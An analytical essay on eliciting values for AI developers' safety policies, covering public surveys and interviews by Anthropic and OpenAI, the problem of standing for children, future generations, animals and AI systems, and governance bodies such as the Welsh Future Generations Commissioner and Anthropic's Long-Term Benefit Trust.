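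Keeney expects decision-makers to hide some objectives deliberately because discussing them in public would do harm. He still thinks they should acknowledge these objectives privately and keep them separate from the others. At Seagate, he asked the executives directly what they hoped to get out of the job, which made personal aims normal and gave those aims a place on the list. An AI developer could do the same for aims involving share prices and careers. It wouldn't have to give these aims any weight in its safety policy, but it could then notice when they were influencing an argument about something else.

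People sometimes give misleading answers because they are trying to accommodate others. Keeney describes a couple choosing a restaurant, where one suggests a place to please the other, who agrees to please the first. They end up somewhere neither likes best. In a company, safety researchers might ask for a two-week delay because they assume the executives would never accept two months, while the executives assume two weeks is all the researchers want. Separate interviews would reveal the misunderstanding, as long as the interviewer reports what people said without naming them.

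Interviewers can uncover a hidden objective by asking whether something else could replace the stated one. Suppose an executive says that the company must stay at the front of the industry in order to do safety research. The interviewer could ask whether it would be just as good if a university did the same research with the same access to the best models. If the executive says no, the company's position serves some other objective besides the research. That objective may be respectable, such as making sure that somebody careful sets the industry's standards, but it should be listed separately.

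Interviewers can also check stated objectives against past decisions. If everyone at a company says they would delay a launch to prevent deaths, the interviewer can ask for an example and find out what the company gave up by delaying. This check is less useful for a young company, which may not have faced such a choice yet.

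## What do members of the public say when developers ask them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have asked well over 100,000 people outside the companies what they want from AI. People mostly talked about health, jobs and how a chatbot should treat them. Neither company appears to have used the answers to set the objectives of its safety policy.

### A survey of 52,000 Americans

Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey series, in June. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over online in November and December 2025, and weighted their answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and race.

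People picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Forty-eight percent chose curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, and 36% chose helping people with disabilities. Technological progress and an easier life tied at 23%. Therapy and relief from loneliness came near the bottom.

People rated how much they feared 20 possible harms on a five-point scale. Job loss worried 64% of them, 56% were worried about "cognitive dependency", where people rely on AI so much that they can no longer think for themselves, and 52% were worried about misinformation. Anthropic counted everyone who chose any point above the lowest, including people who were only somewhat worried, so the figures show how common each fear is but not how strong.

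Job loss was the most common fear in every state and among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% feared job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. Anthropic suggests that regular users may have learned to work alongside AI or seen its limits.

Worry about dependency doesn't closely follow actual dependence either. Only about a fifth of the people who worried about it said they would feel significant disruption if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Anthropic concludes that people are mostly anticipating a problem. Alternatively, people who value thinking for themselves may both avoid AI and worry about dependency, in which case their worry reflects their values more than their forecasts.

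Anthropic also asked respondents what should happen to make sure AI develops in humanity's interest. Among their top three choices, 47% included legal liability for AI companies, 44% included putting safety ahead of growth, and 27% included slowing development for safety. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, while 43% trusted independent experts.

Because people chose from fixed lists and nobody asked them why, the survey mostly collected opinions and means. One pair of questions came closer to revealing their reasons. About 75% of people thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs, even for the tasks they thought it did best. If they cared about work only for what it produces, we would expect them to welcome a capable substitute. They may enjoy the work, take pride in it,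 or expect that an AI that helps them at first will eventually replace them. The survey can't distinguish these reasons, although a developer would need to respond to each differently.

Anthropic says its proposed framework for government regulation of advanced AI and its policy proposal on jobs and the economy are relevant to the findings. It doesn't mention its own safety policy in its announcement.

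### Interviews with 81,000 users

Anthropic had already interviewed its own customers in much more depth. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes interviews with 80,508 users of the company's Claude chatbot from 159 countries, in 70 languages. The company invited everyone with an account to take part during one week in December 2025. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, using a tool that Anthropic had first tested on 1,250 professionals.

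The interviewer first asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" It then asked what achieving this would make possible. Many people started with productivity and went on to describe other goals. Someone who wanted AI to handle their emails might really want more time with their family. An office worker in Colombia was glad to have cooked with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

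This follow-up question works much like Keeney's "Why is this objective important?" Without it, more people would have seemed to want faster work for its own sake. Claude then sorted each person's main hope into a category. About 19% wanted to do better and more meaningful work, 14% wanted personal growth or better health, 14% wanted help with organising their lives, and 11% wanted more time for family and leisure. Only 9% mainly wanted to solve problems such as disease or poverty, but the question was about what AI would do "for you".

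A single follow-up question doesn't always reveal a person's ultimate goal. About 10% of people wanted financial independence, which for most of them is presumably a means to something else. Anthropic noticed that users in East Asia often connected money with duties to their families, and one person in Korea wanted money to support their parents in retirement. The category "financial independence" doesn't distinguish this person from someone who wants to stop working.

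People also described how AI might develop in ways that went against their hopes or values, raising an average of 2.3 concerns each. The most common were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and the loss of human autonomy (22%). Malicious use, a category that covers everything from scams to biological weapons, came up in 13% of interviews. Existential risk came up in 6.7%, less often than the complaint that AI was too restricted (11.7%).

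The complaint about restrictions matters for safety policies because filters that block dangerous biological questions also block some harmless ones. But a survey of existing users is a poor way to decide how strict those filters should be. Users lose out when Claude refuses a question, but the people an epidemic would kill may never have used Claude, so the survey would leave them out.

Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. It planned to study further whether Claude improves people's wellbeing, and said it was designing more research on economic harm. It was also working with scientists and non-profit organisations to help achieve the larger social benefits. These are reasonable responses to what users said, but they concern products and research rather than the conditions for releasing a model.

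### Public input on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI has asked fewer people a narrower question. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its models should behave, so that it could compare their views with its Model Spec.

Participants saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible responses, which they ranked and commented on. They didn't read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

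The 80% figure measures people's agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, and OpenAI admits that another model might read it differently. OpenAI had also trained the model it used partly on data about human preferences, so that model may have agreed with people because of its training, even where the Model Spec was vague.

OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. Staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to accept changes to the highest-ranking rules, which users and businesses can't override, so the public had the least influence over the rules OpenAI considers most important.

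During this review, OpenAI weighed people's preferences against what it calls "our safety policy", without specifying whether that means the Preparedness Framework. It also weighed them against dangers that participants couldn't see in a single conversation. For example, a permissive rule about political persuasion might seem harmless in one exchange but allow manipulation on a huge scale. OpenAI therefore used its safety policy to decide how to act on the public's views, but there is no sign that those views influenced the policy itself.

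In a follow-up, OpenAI studied why people preferred one response to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same participants, who had also rated criteria for a good response from -10 to 10 and written some of their own. Removing unusable material left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and they didn't want the model to suggest that poorer people are lazy. Evidence and balance are mostly means to an end, which some participants said was letting users reach their own conclusions. Avoiding the insult looks more like an end in itself, since people can reasonably object to an insult even if it has no further effect.

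The criteria partly predicted which responses people preferred. In a second study with 982 people, participants chose the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria matched the group's combined ranking of each pair about 75% of the time, which suggests that a group's values predict the group's preferences better than those of any one member.

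Hitzig and colleagues also scored several versions of GPT-5, and an internal version that complies more often with harmful requests scored lowest. This suggests that participants wanted some safeguards. But they were judging chatbot responses, so they had no chance to say whether OpenAI should release a model or how much risk it should accept.

### From public comments to a moral graph

These exercises built on two earlier experiments, one with Anthropic and one that OpenAI supported. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on a website and voted on one another's (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

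The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test and was about as good at language and mathematics as the other model.

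Participants could shape only what a constitution can control. Huang and colleagues rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because training a model on that principle wouldn't enable it to report anything. This was sensible, but by the same rule they would presumably have rejected "The company should not release a model that helps people make weapons", because it concerns the company rather than the model.

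Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, thought this method didn't collect values. Participants had agreed with comments such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people who disagree about almost everything can both vote for the second comment, because neither has to say what the right thing is.

Klingefjord and his colleagues wanted to find the values behind such statements. They defined a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for more than its usefulness in that choice. In their example, someone choosing a restaurant for a meal with a close friend needs it to be open, but that is only a practical requirement. The person also considers whether it is quiet and intimate enough for a real conversation, which reflects what they value about the friendship.

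The researchers tested the method on 500 people, chosen to represent the US by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked each participant what an AI system should consider when responding to the question they had picked.

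If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good the slogan was meant to make possible, or what the person paid attention to when deciding that it was right. If they couldn't say, the chatbot asked about a time when they had lived by this value, or about someone they admired for it. It also checked whether each thing they named mattered in itself or only as a means to something else. It then wrote the result on a "values card", which the person could edit.

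For the abortion question, "pro-choice" is a position, and "freedom" is too vague to guide a response. The card behind them might describe looking for ways to help the girl make her own decision without pushing any other agenda. The card behind "follow the word of the religious leader" might describe helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. One adviser could easily act on both cards, even though the two positions conflict.

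With the chatbot's help, 97% of participants produced a card, including some who began with slogans like "Abortion is murder". To connect the cards, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. When most of them agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. In one part of it, participants judged it wiser to help someone put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of different viewpoints.

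About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, including people whose value others had judged less wise. Three-quarters gained respect for the other participants. The median time was only 15 minutes, so the interviews can't have been very deep, though keeping 500 people talking for much longer would be hard.

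Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the graph would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. They found 60 conversations in which women said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these conversations, "informed autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people took part. It came up in only about 13 of the 60 (22%), so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

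A bigger problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of values seem like a gain in wisdom. Participants could reject a story, but a persuasive one might have led them to approve of a change they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and suggest replacing its stories with real ones.

The moral graph gets closer to people's ends than the other exercises do, because its interviewer tried to remove answers that people valued only as means to something else. But the ends it found were about advising someone well, and a safety policy needs ends that a developer can use to compare the effects of different decisions. A developer could use the same method to ask what it should pay attention to when deciding whether to release a model.

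The researchers hadn't yet trained a model on the graph when they published it. OpenAI funded them through its grants for experiments in public input, and according to OODA Loop, OpenAI's Collective Alignment team grew out of the same programme.

### Sorting what people said

The "why?" test applies to answers from the two Anthropic exercises. Only the reason for automating emails comes from interviews, and the other reasons are guesses about what people might say.

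| Answer | Why might it be important? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cure diseases | Fewer people suffer or die early | Means, one step from an end |
| Prevent job loss | People keep their income, and work gives some of them a purpose | Means, and perhaps also an end |
| Avoid dependence on AI | People can cope when AI fails, and they run their own lives | Means, and perhaps also an end |
| Automate emails | More time with family | Means |
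| Make AI companies liable for harm | Companies take more care, and victims get compensation | Means, and perhaps also an end |
| Put safety ahead of growth | It settles what to do when the two conflict | A trade-off between objectives |

Job loss is the most difficult worry to sort. Developers could find out whether people want jobs for the income by asking, "Suppose that everyone who lost a job to AI received the same income for life. Would you still be worried?" People who said no would want protection from poverty, which a government could provide through taxes and benefits. Those who said yes would want something from work that money wouldn't replace, such as purpose, company or the respect of others. Since 64% of Americans have this worry, it would be useful to know how many are in each group.

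The demand for liability may also combine two aims: making companies careful and having them meet what they owe to the people they injure. Strict inspections would serve the first aim just as well if they prevented as many accidents, but the second would still be a reason for liability even if liability prevented none.

Putting safety ahead of growth may be the most relevant answer for a safety policy, although it isn't a separate objective. The result suggests that 44% of Americans would count companies giving up some growth to reduce risk among their top priorities. It doesn't show how much growth they would want companies to give up, or what they mean by safety, which could include protecting children from harmful conversations as well as preventing epidemics.

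### Do safety policies miss what people care about?

Safety policies focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the people in these exercises talked more about jobs, dependence and health. Either developers are protecting too little of what people value, or people haven't thought much about rare disasters.

The strongest argument against the policies concerns dependence. In the interviews, 22% of users worried about losing autonomy, for instance because AI would make decisions without oversight or people would become passive. This adds to the case for including human control in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since these users describe a personal, smaller-scale version of the loss of control that the company's leaders say they fear for the world.

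Job loss could be a severe harm on a literal reading of OpenAI's definition. If five million people lost jobs paying $50,000 a year, they would lose $250 billion a year in wages. But their employers would save the same amount, so it's unclear whether this counts as economic damage. The losses would also probably build up gradually and be at least partly reversible, which would exclude them under OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk.

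Developers' safety policies already cover health, but mostly as a benefit of AI. Americans' hopes for cures support Anthropic's decision to weigh benefits against risks, because a policy based only on the deaths AI causes would leave out what many people most want from AI. But we can't tell from those hopes how much extra risk of an epidemic people would accept for an earlier cure.

In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Nelson argues that AI governance should start from "public values", the goals that nearly everyone in a society supports even if they disagree about how to reach them. He criticizes the one-sentence statement in which AI executives and scientists called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. He thinks few people could disagree with it and that it gives little guidance on what to do.

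Nelson cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman. Over 90% supported principles including physical safety, free speech and gender equality, and over 80% supported privacy, access to health care and economic opportunity. On this evidence, safety policies protect something that almost everyone values, but leave out several others that are nearly as popular. Wide support for a value doesn't show how much people would give up for it, though. A developer could also agree with the whole list and still leave most of it to governments.

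The other explanation is that people haven't considered rare disasters. Americans' most common fears were near-term and concrete, and each had a precedent in an older technology. Most people have seen a factory close and hardly anyone has seen an engineered epidemic, so it would be natural for them to think of jobs first, even if they would care more about an epidemic once they considered it.

If this were the whole explanation, people should mention disasters much more often when they see them on a list. They do, but the same is true of other fears:

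| Fear | Americans who worried, from a list | Claude users who raised it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 64% | 22% |
| Dependence on AI | 56% | 16% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 14% |
| AI beyond human control | Between 25% and 50% | 7% |

Anthropic reports that each harm on the list, including AI "going rogue", worried at least a quarter of people, and that only the top three worried a majority, which gives the range in the last row. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people differ and the categories don't match exactly. Still, each fear was roughly three or more times as common when people saw it on a list. Loss of control doesn't stand out enough to suggest that people had overlooked it more than the other harms.

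Worry is also a poor measure of what people value, because it depends on how likely they think a harm is. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 30% chance of losing her job to AI and a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in an attack that AI made possible. Even if she considers dying 200 times as bad as losing her job, she could reasonably worry more about her job, since 30% of 1 is 0.3 and 0.1% of 200 is only 0.2. She could then rank job loss first in a survey of fears and still agree entirely with a safety policy that put preventing deaths first.

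A developer could separate people's values from their forecasts by asking them to suppose that each harm was about to happen and that they could prevent only one. It could then give them a few days to learn about the risks, discuss them and answer again. If their answers shifted towards preventing disasters, that would suggest they hadn't considered disasters enough before. If they still wanted to protect jobs or autonomy after hearing the best case for concentrating on epidemics, the developer would have a much weaker excuse for leaving these out of its policy. Nelson also favours this kind of deliberation, because people's opinions about a new technology can change quickly while the values behind them tend to stay the same.

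Until someone does this, the case for adding autonomy to a safety policy is stronger than the case for adding jobs. People named autonomy without being shown a list, and both companies say they want humans to stay in control. With jobs, it isn't yet clear what people want to protect, or whether delaying a model would protect it.

### Who sets the questions

Each company decided whom to ask and what to ask about. The Public Record covers only the US, though Anthropic plans to expand it. The interviews covered far more countries but included only people who had found Claude useful enough to open an account. The interviewer also asked about hopes before fears. OpenAI's participants had to read English. None of these exercises could reach everyone a model might harm, and some people can't answer a survey.

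In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied the preferences about AI responses of 15,000 people, using representative samples from five countries, and found that they varied a great deal. Developers should therefore be careful about treating a broad consensus among Americans as a consensus among people in general.

The questions probably restrict the results even more than the samples do. A person can't choose a hope that isn't among the 17 listed, or comment on a release decision when the company shows them only chatbot responses. OpenAI says that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback it received, and that participants judged each behaviour by itself, so someone could approve of erotic content without considering how to keep it away from children.

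For a safety policy, the missing questions are about trade-offs. An interviewer might describe a model that would save 5,000 lives by making a cancer drug available sooner, but would add a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic that killed ten million people. The expected number of deaths from the epidemic is ten, so a person who wanted only to minimise expected deaths would release the model. Someone who still refused after seeing this calculation would be giving special weight to disasters. The developer could learn whether people give disasters this weight without asking them to understand virology.

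Asking the public about a trade-off like this is also a better use of their time than asking where to set a capability threshold, which depends more on technical knowledge. So far, developers have mostly consulted the public about chatbot behaviour, where the company can easily change a rule, and have set the objectives of their safety policies themselves.

Neither company has to act on what it hears. OpenAI describes public input as one of the ways to "help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves. But the company chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and decided which changes to accept, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It did publish its data and a list of the changes it accepted and rejected, so outsiders can check some of its choices.

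A developer could give the public more influence by committing to how it will respond before it knows the answers. It might promise to add loss of human control to the harms in its safety policy, or publish its reasons for refusing, if most of a representative group wanted to protect human control even at the expense of some lives after several days of discussion. It would also help to let someone else choose the participants and write the questions, since only 15% of Americans trust AI companies with such decisions.

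## Who speaks for those who cannot be asked?

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide whom to survey before anybody could answer. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that anyone who tries to derive values from people's views has to make such decisions alone. He thinks the designers of AI systems that take their ethics from society must choose whose values to include (standing), how to measure those values, and how to combine them.

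A survey can't settle these choices because somebody has to make them before it can begin. A company could hold a vote on who should vote, but it would first have to decide who could take part in that earlier vote. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

How designers measure people's values can also decide the outcome. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns her values from her driving will speed, while one that learns them from a questionnaire will save fuel. Either method could plausibly show what she really values, so the designer who picks one makes an ethical choice for her.

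Some developers may consult the public to avoid imposing their own views, and others to avoid thinking about ethics. Baum accepts a weaker form of the first reason and rejects the second. Consulting the public reduces how much of their own ethics designers build into the AI, but they still have to make the ethical decision of who counts as the public.

Even a company that consults nobody about its safety policy has to decide whose deaths count as harm, which is a question of standing. A company can count people's interests without asking for their views. A baby, for example, has no views about AI but has a strong interest in not dying in an epidemic. Someone else has to work out what the baby's interests are, which Baum calls measurement by proxy.

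### People abroad, and children

Most people outside the developer's country could answer a survey if somebody sent them one in their language, but they have no say in the decision. A nurse in Dhaka can't vote for the legislators who regulate a Californian company, and she probably doesn't own its shares, but she would be treating patients if one of its models helped start an epidemic.

People who are not consulted about a technology can object that it may harm them. Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that people have a right to contribute to discussions about technologies that profoundly affect them, and that principles drawn up without them lack legitimacy. They cite the AI researcher Shakir Mohamed, who worries that people in the field work "within restricted geographies and people" and assume that everyone welcomes what they make.

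The main argument against giving everyone it affects a say in a developer's safety policy is that a company can't consult eight billion people, and that their governments already speak for them. A government could ban the company's chatbot, but the ban wouldn't protect its citizens from an epidemic that began in another country. Some governments also represent their citizens poorly.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions of the worst harms cover her interests, since they count a death in Dhaka the same as one in San Francisco, but they don't take her views into account. Standards bodies ask for somewhat more. Ziosi and colleagues report that an ISO/IEC standard on AI risk includes affected communities and society at large among the stakeholders to identify, and that an IEEE standard also requires developers to identify people affected only indirectly. For self-driving cars, the IEEE's examples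 include pedestrians, taxi drivers' unions and disability advocates. But the methods for involving such people are still limited, or developers don't use them.

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. Democracies leave them out of elections because they can't yet judge whom to vote for, and surveys usually leave them out too, though Anthropic's survey of Americans included 16- and 17-year-olds. Children's claim to be considered is at least as strong as an adult's, because they will live with the consequences for longer. Leaving them out can also change the result, since young people's values differ from older people's.

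One objection is that parents speak for their children. Baum accepts that leaving children out may not matter much as long as their parents have standing, because parents invest so heavily in them. This seems right for epidemics, which parents and children both want to avoid, but less convincing for dependence on AI. A tired parent may be glad of a chatbot that keeps a nine-year-old quiet every evening, but at 20 the child may regret having depended on it.

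OpenAI and Anthropic protect children mainly as users. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December 2025, and Anthropic's terms have required users of Claude to be adults. Neither company's definition of the worst harms singles out children. A developer that counted years of life lost rather than deaths would give children extra weight, even without mentioning them.

### People who are not yet born

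Nobody can survey people who don't yet exist, and living people tend to care less about events that are further away. Baum concludes that a system will probably neglect future generations unless its designers give them standing from the start.

The argument for counting future people is simple. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. It would be strange to say that her injury doesn't matter because she wasn't born when he left the glass. There may also be a great many future people, since the Earth should stay habitable for perhaps a few billion years.

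One argument against representing future people appeals to democracy. The economist Stephen Marglin wrote in 1963 that he considered it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of current members of the body politic. A company isn't a democracy, but its directors could similarly argue that they answer to living people, who can care about their descendants if they wish.

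Parfit himself raised a stranger objection, the non-identity problem. If a developer delays a powerful model by two years, people will change jobs, meet different partners and have children at different times. After a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have been born without the delay. So if their lives are worth living, the people of 2200 can't complain that the developer made *them* worse off, because without the delay they wouldn't exist. Parfit thought this should make no difference to what we do, and most people would probably still condemn a company that buried leaking waste for future generations to find.

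Anthropic's legal purpose comes closest to giving future people standing. Willison (2026), a programmer who read the company's corporate documents, found that in 2021 it promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later documents replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's safety policy covers future people only by implication, where it mentions existential threats, and has no rule for weighing their interests against those of people alive today. OpenAI's mission is to benefit "all of humanity", which may or may not include future people.

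### Animals and AI systems

Researchers can't ask cows what they want. They can watch what cows do and scan their brains, but Baum points out that nobody knows what it is like to be a cow, so interpreting the results takes sweeping assumptions. Sometimes the assumptions are fairly safe. For example, researchers have measured how heavy a door a hen will push to reach a nest, and a hen that keeps pushing presumably wants to get there.

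The case for considering animals' interests rests on their ability to suffer. Baum worries about farm robots that learn their values only from people. Robots that learned their values from managers could make factory farming even worse if they replaced farmhands who had some sympathy for the animals.

Some philosophers reply that morality is an agreement among beings who can keep it, which animals can't. One problem with this view is that babies aren't parties to the agreement either. A more practical objection is that people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, so a policy that gave each of them even a little weight might become a policy about farming. A developer could avoid this by counting only the harm that its models add, for example by helping someone spread a disease among pigs. Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, such a disease would count only because of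 its economic damage.

The EU's code of practice lists non-human welfare as an example of the wider concerns that developers can consider when they look for risks. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, goes further and asks Claude to weigh the welfare of any non-human beings whose interests matter morally. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to consider the welfare of pigs when it answers a farmer's question, but the company's policy for deciding whether to release Claude doesn't mention harm to pigs among the worst harms.

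AI systems are an odd addition to this list because a chatbot will immediately answer any question about its interests. Its answers are poor evidence, though, because its developer trained it to talk about itself in a certain way. Baum suggested that it might be possible to infer an AI system's values from its source code, perhaps very precisely, but the behaviour of today's models comes from billions of learned numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

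If some AI systems can suffer or have other interests, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should disqualify them from consideration. Nobody knows whether any of them can. The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard proposed that an AI system should have legal standing if it has complex interaction skills, is conscious of itself and can pursue the good of a group. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody should build such machines. Baum replies that this could mean giving up some of the most useful machines.

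The problem is made worse by the fact that anyone with enough servers can copy an AI system a million times. If each copy had a vote, the copies would soon outvote everyone else. Baum compares refusing them the vote on these grounds to apartheid, under which a white minority in South Africa disenfranchised the Black majority. But granting it could hand control to the copies, or to whoever pays for the servers. This is a good reason to consider the interests of AI systems separately from whether they should vote. A developer could treat an AI system's suffering as a harm without letting the system help choose the safety policy.

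Anthropic has taken some small steps in this direction. In November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences it has about future models, though it didn't promise to act on them. Its safety policy doesn't appear to count harm to AI systems, and an earlier version required the company to delete a dangerous model's weights in some circumstances. Deleting the model would still be right if it threatened thousands of people, but if models have interests, deletion also does a harm that the policy left out.

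### Imagining the absent

One substitute for asking future people is to appoint someone to play their role. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2017), in *Negotiating with the Future*, tested this in Japan with a game for groups of three. Each group chose between a payment of 3,600 yen and one of 2,700 yen. If it took the larger payment, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. If the first four groups all did so, the fifth would find nothing left, whereas groups that took the smaller payment could go on receiving 2,700 yen indefinitely.

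Groups of three chose the smaller, sustainable payment 28% of the time. When the Japanese researchers added one sentence of instructions asking one member to speak for later groups, the figure rose to 60%. They call the general approach "future design", and the town of Yahaba has used it in planning. Hara and colleagues (2019) found that residents who took the part of people living there in 2060 had different priorities from residents who spoke as themselves.

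The game shows that a representative can make people more generous to those who come later, although the players may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. It didn't test whether a representative knows what later people want, because everyone knew that the next group would want more money. An AI developer wouldn't have that advantage. Someone who spoke for the people of 2090 might demand a long delay, to keep the world safe for them, or a quick release, so that their parents didn't die of cancer.

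The philosopher John Rawls proposed another way to take absent people into account, which was to imagine people choosing their society's principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, healthy or ill. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried this with 2,508 people in five studies. In one version, participants played a game in which four players gathered wood from separate fields, some with many trees and others with few. They had to choose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of helping the best-placed player, which produced the most wood in total, or that of helping the worst-off player.

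Participants who chose before they knew which field they would get were more likely than the others to want the assistant to help the worst-off player, and to explain their choice in terms of fairness without being prompted. Neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the difference. When they later learned their position and chose again, they were also more likely to stick to their principle even if they could have gained by dropping it.

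Members of a safety committee could similarly choose a rule for releasing models as if each of them might turn out to be a shareholder, a patient waiting for a new drug or the nurse in Dhaka. But the participants in the experiment didn't know which field they would get, while committee members would only be pretending not to know their own positions. A member with $20 million in shares could easily let them influence the choice.

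The veil can reduce the influence of self-interest, but the committee would first have to decide who is behind it, which is Baum's first choice. Rawls assumed that everyone there belonged to the same generation without knowing which one, and asked how much they would want earlier generations to have saved for them. He did not include animals. If a committee member might turn out to be a pig, or a person who will never be born unless the company acts carefully, the exercise could lead to a very different answer.

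### A commissioner and a trust

Since 2016, Wales has had an official guardian for people not yet born, the Future Generations Commissioner. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 created the post and requires ministers, councils and other public bodies to consider the long term. The commissioner, whom Welsh ministers appoint for seven years, checks whether these bodies do so. The commissioner can't veto their decisions but can make formal recommendations. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of meeting the same goal, and it must publish its response.

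The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion plan for a new stretch of motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government dropped it in 2019. The first minister cited the plan's cost and environmental impact, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition mattered.

The living can easily dismiss a guardian appointed for future generations. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended. Hungary merged its independent commissioner's office into a general ombudsman's office in 2012.

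Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that, unlike customers and suppliers, members of the public who are harmed by the company's decisions can't bargain with it. The Trust is meant to give the directors a reason to consider those people. Its five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and its purpose is the same as the company's. Anthropic expected the Trust to stay out of everyday business and concentrate on extreme events, for instance by ensuring that the company's leaders have an incentive to check models for catastrophic risks rather than to be first to market.

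The Trust's main power is to choose directors. In 2023, Anthropic planned for the Trust to elect a majority of the board within four years, and it announced that Trust-appointed directors had become a majority when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss Anthropic's chief executive itself and would have to work through the directors. The Trust has a more direct power under the safety policy, which requires its approval for any Risk Report that relies heavily on the dangers of competitors' models.

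The documents Anthropic filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public show a limit on the Trust's majority. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, on this committee, using an exemption from the stock exchange's usual rule on independence.

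If the founders and the Trust disagreed about whether to release a dangerous model, the deciding vote could belong to a director whom neither side can replace alone. That may be reasonable for a company, but it gives the Trust weaker control than "a majority of the board" suggests. Anthropic has described the Trust using its powers only to make appointments, and there is no public record of it removing a director or stopping a release.

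### How would anyone know that a representative was wrong?

All these representatives owe their positions to living people, and often to the people they are supposed to watch. Welsh ministers pick the commissioner. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company. They chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, this way (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees have had distinguished careers in law, global health, security and AI safety, but they may share assumptions about what is good for humanity that a rice farmer in Laos would reject.

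*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how someone could exploit such choices to get the values they want. Without falsifying anything, a developer could appoint a guardian for the future who was known to believe that faster AI progress would save the most lives, and then follow the guardian's advice.

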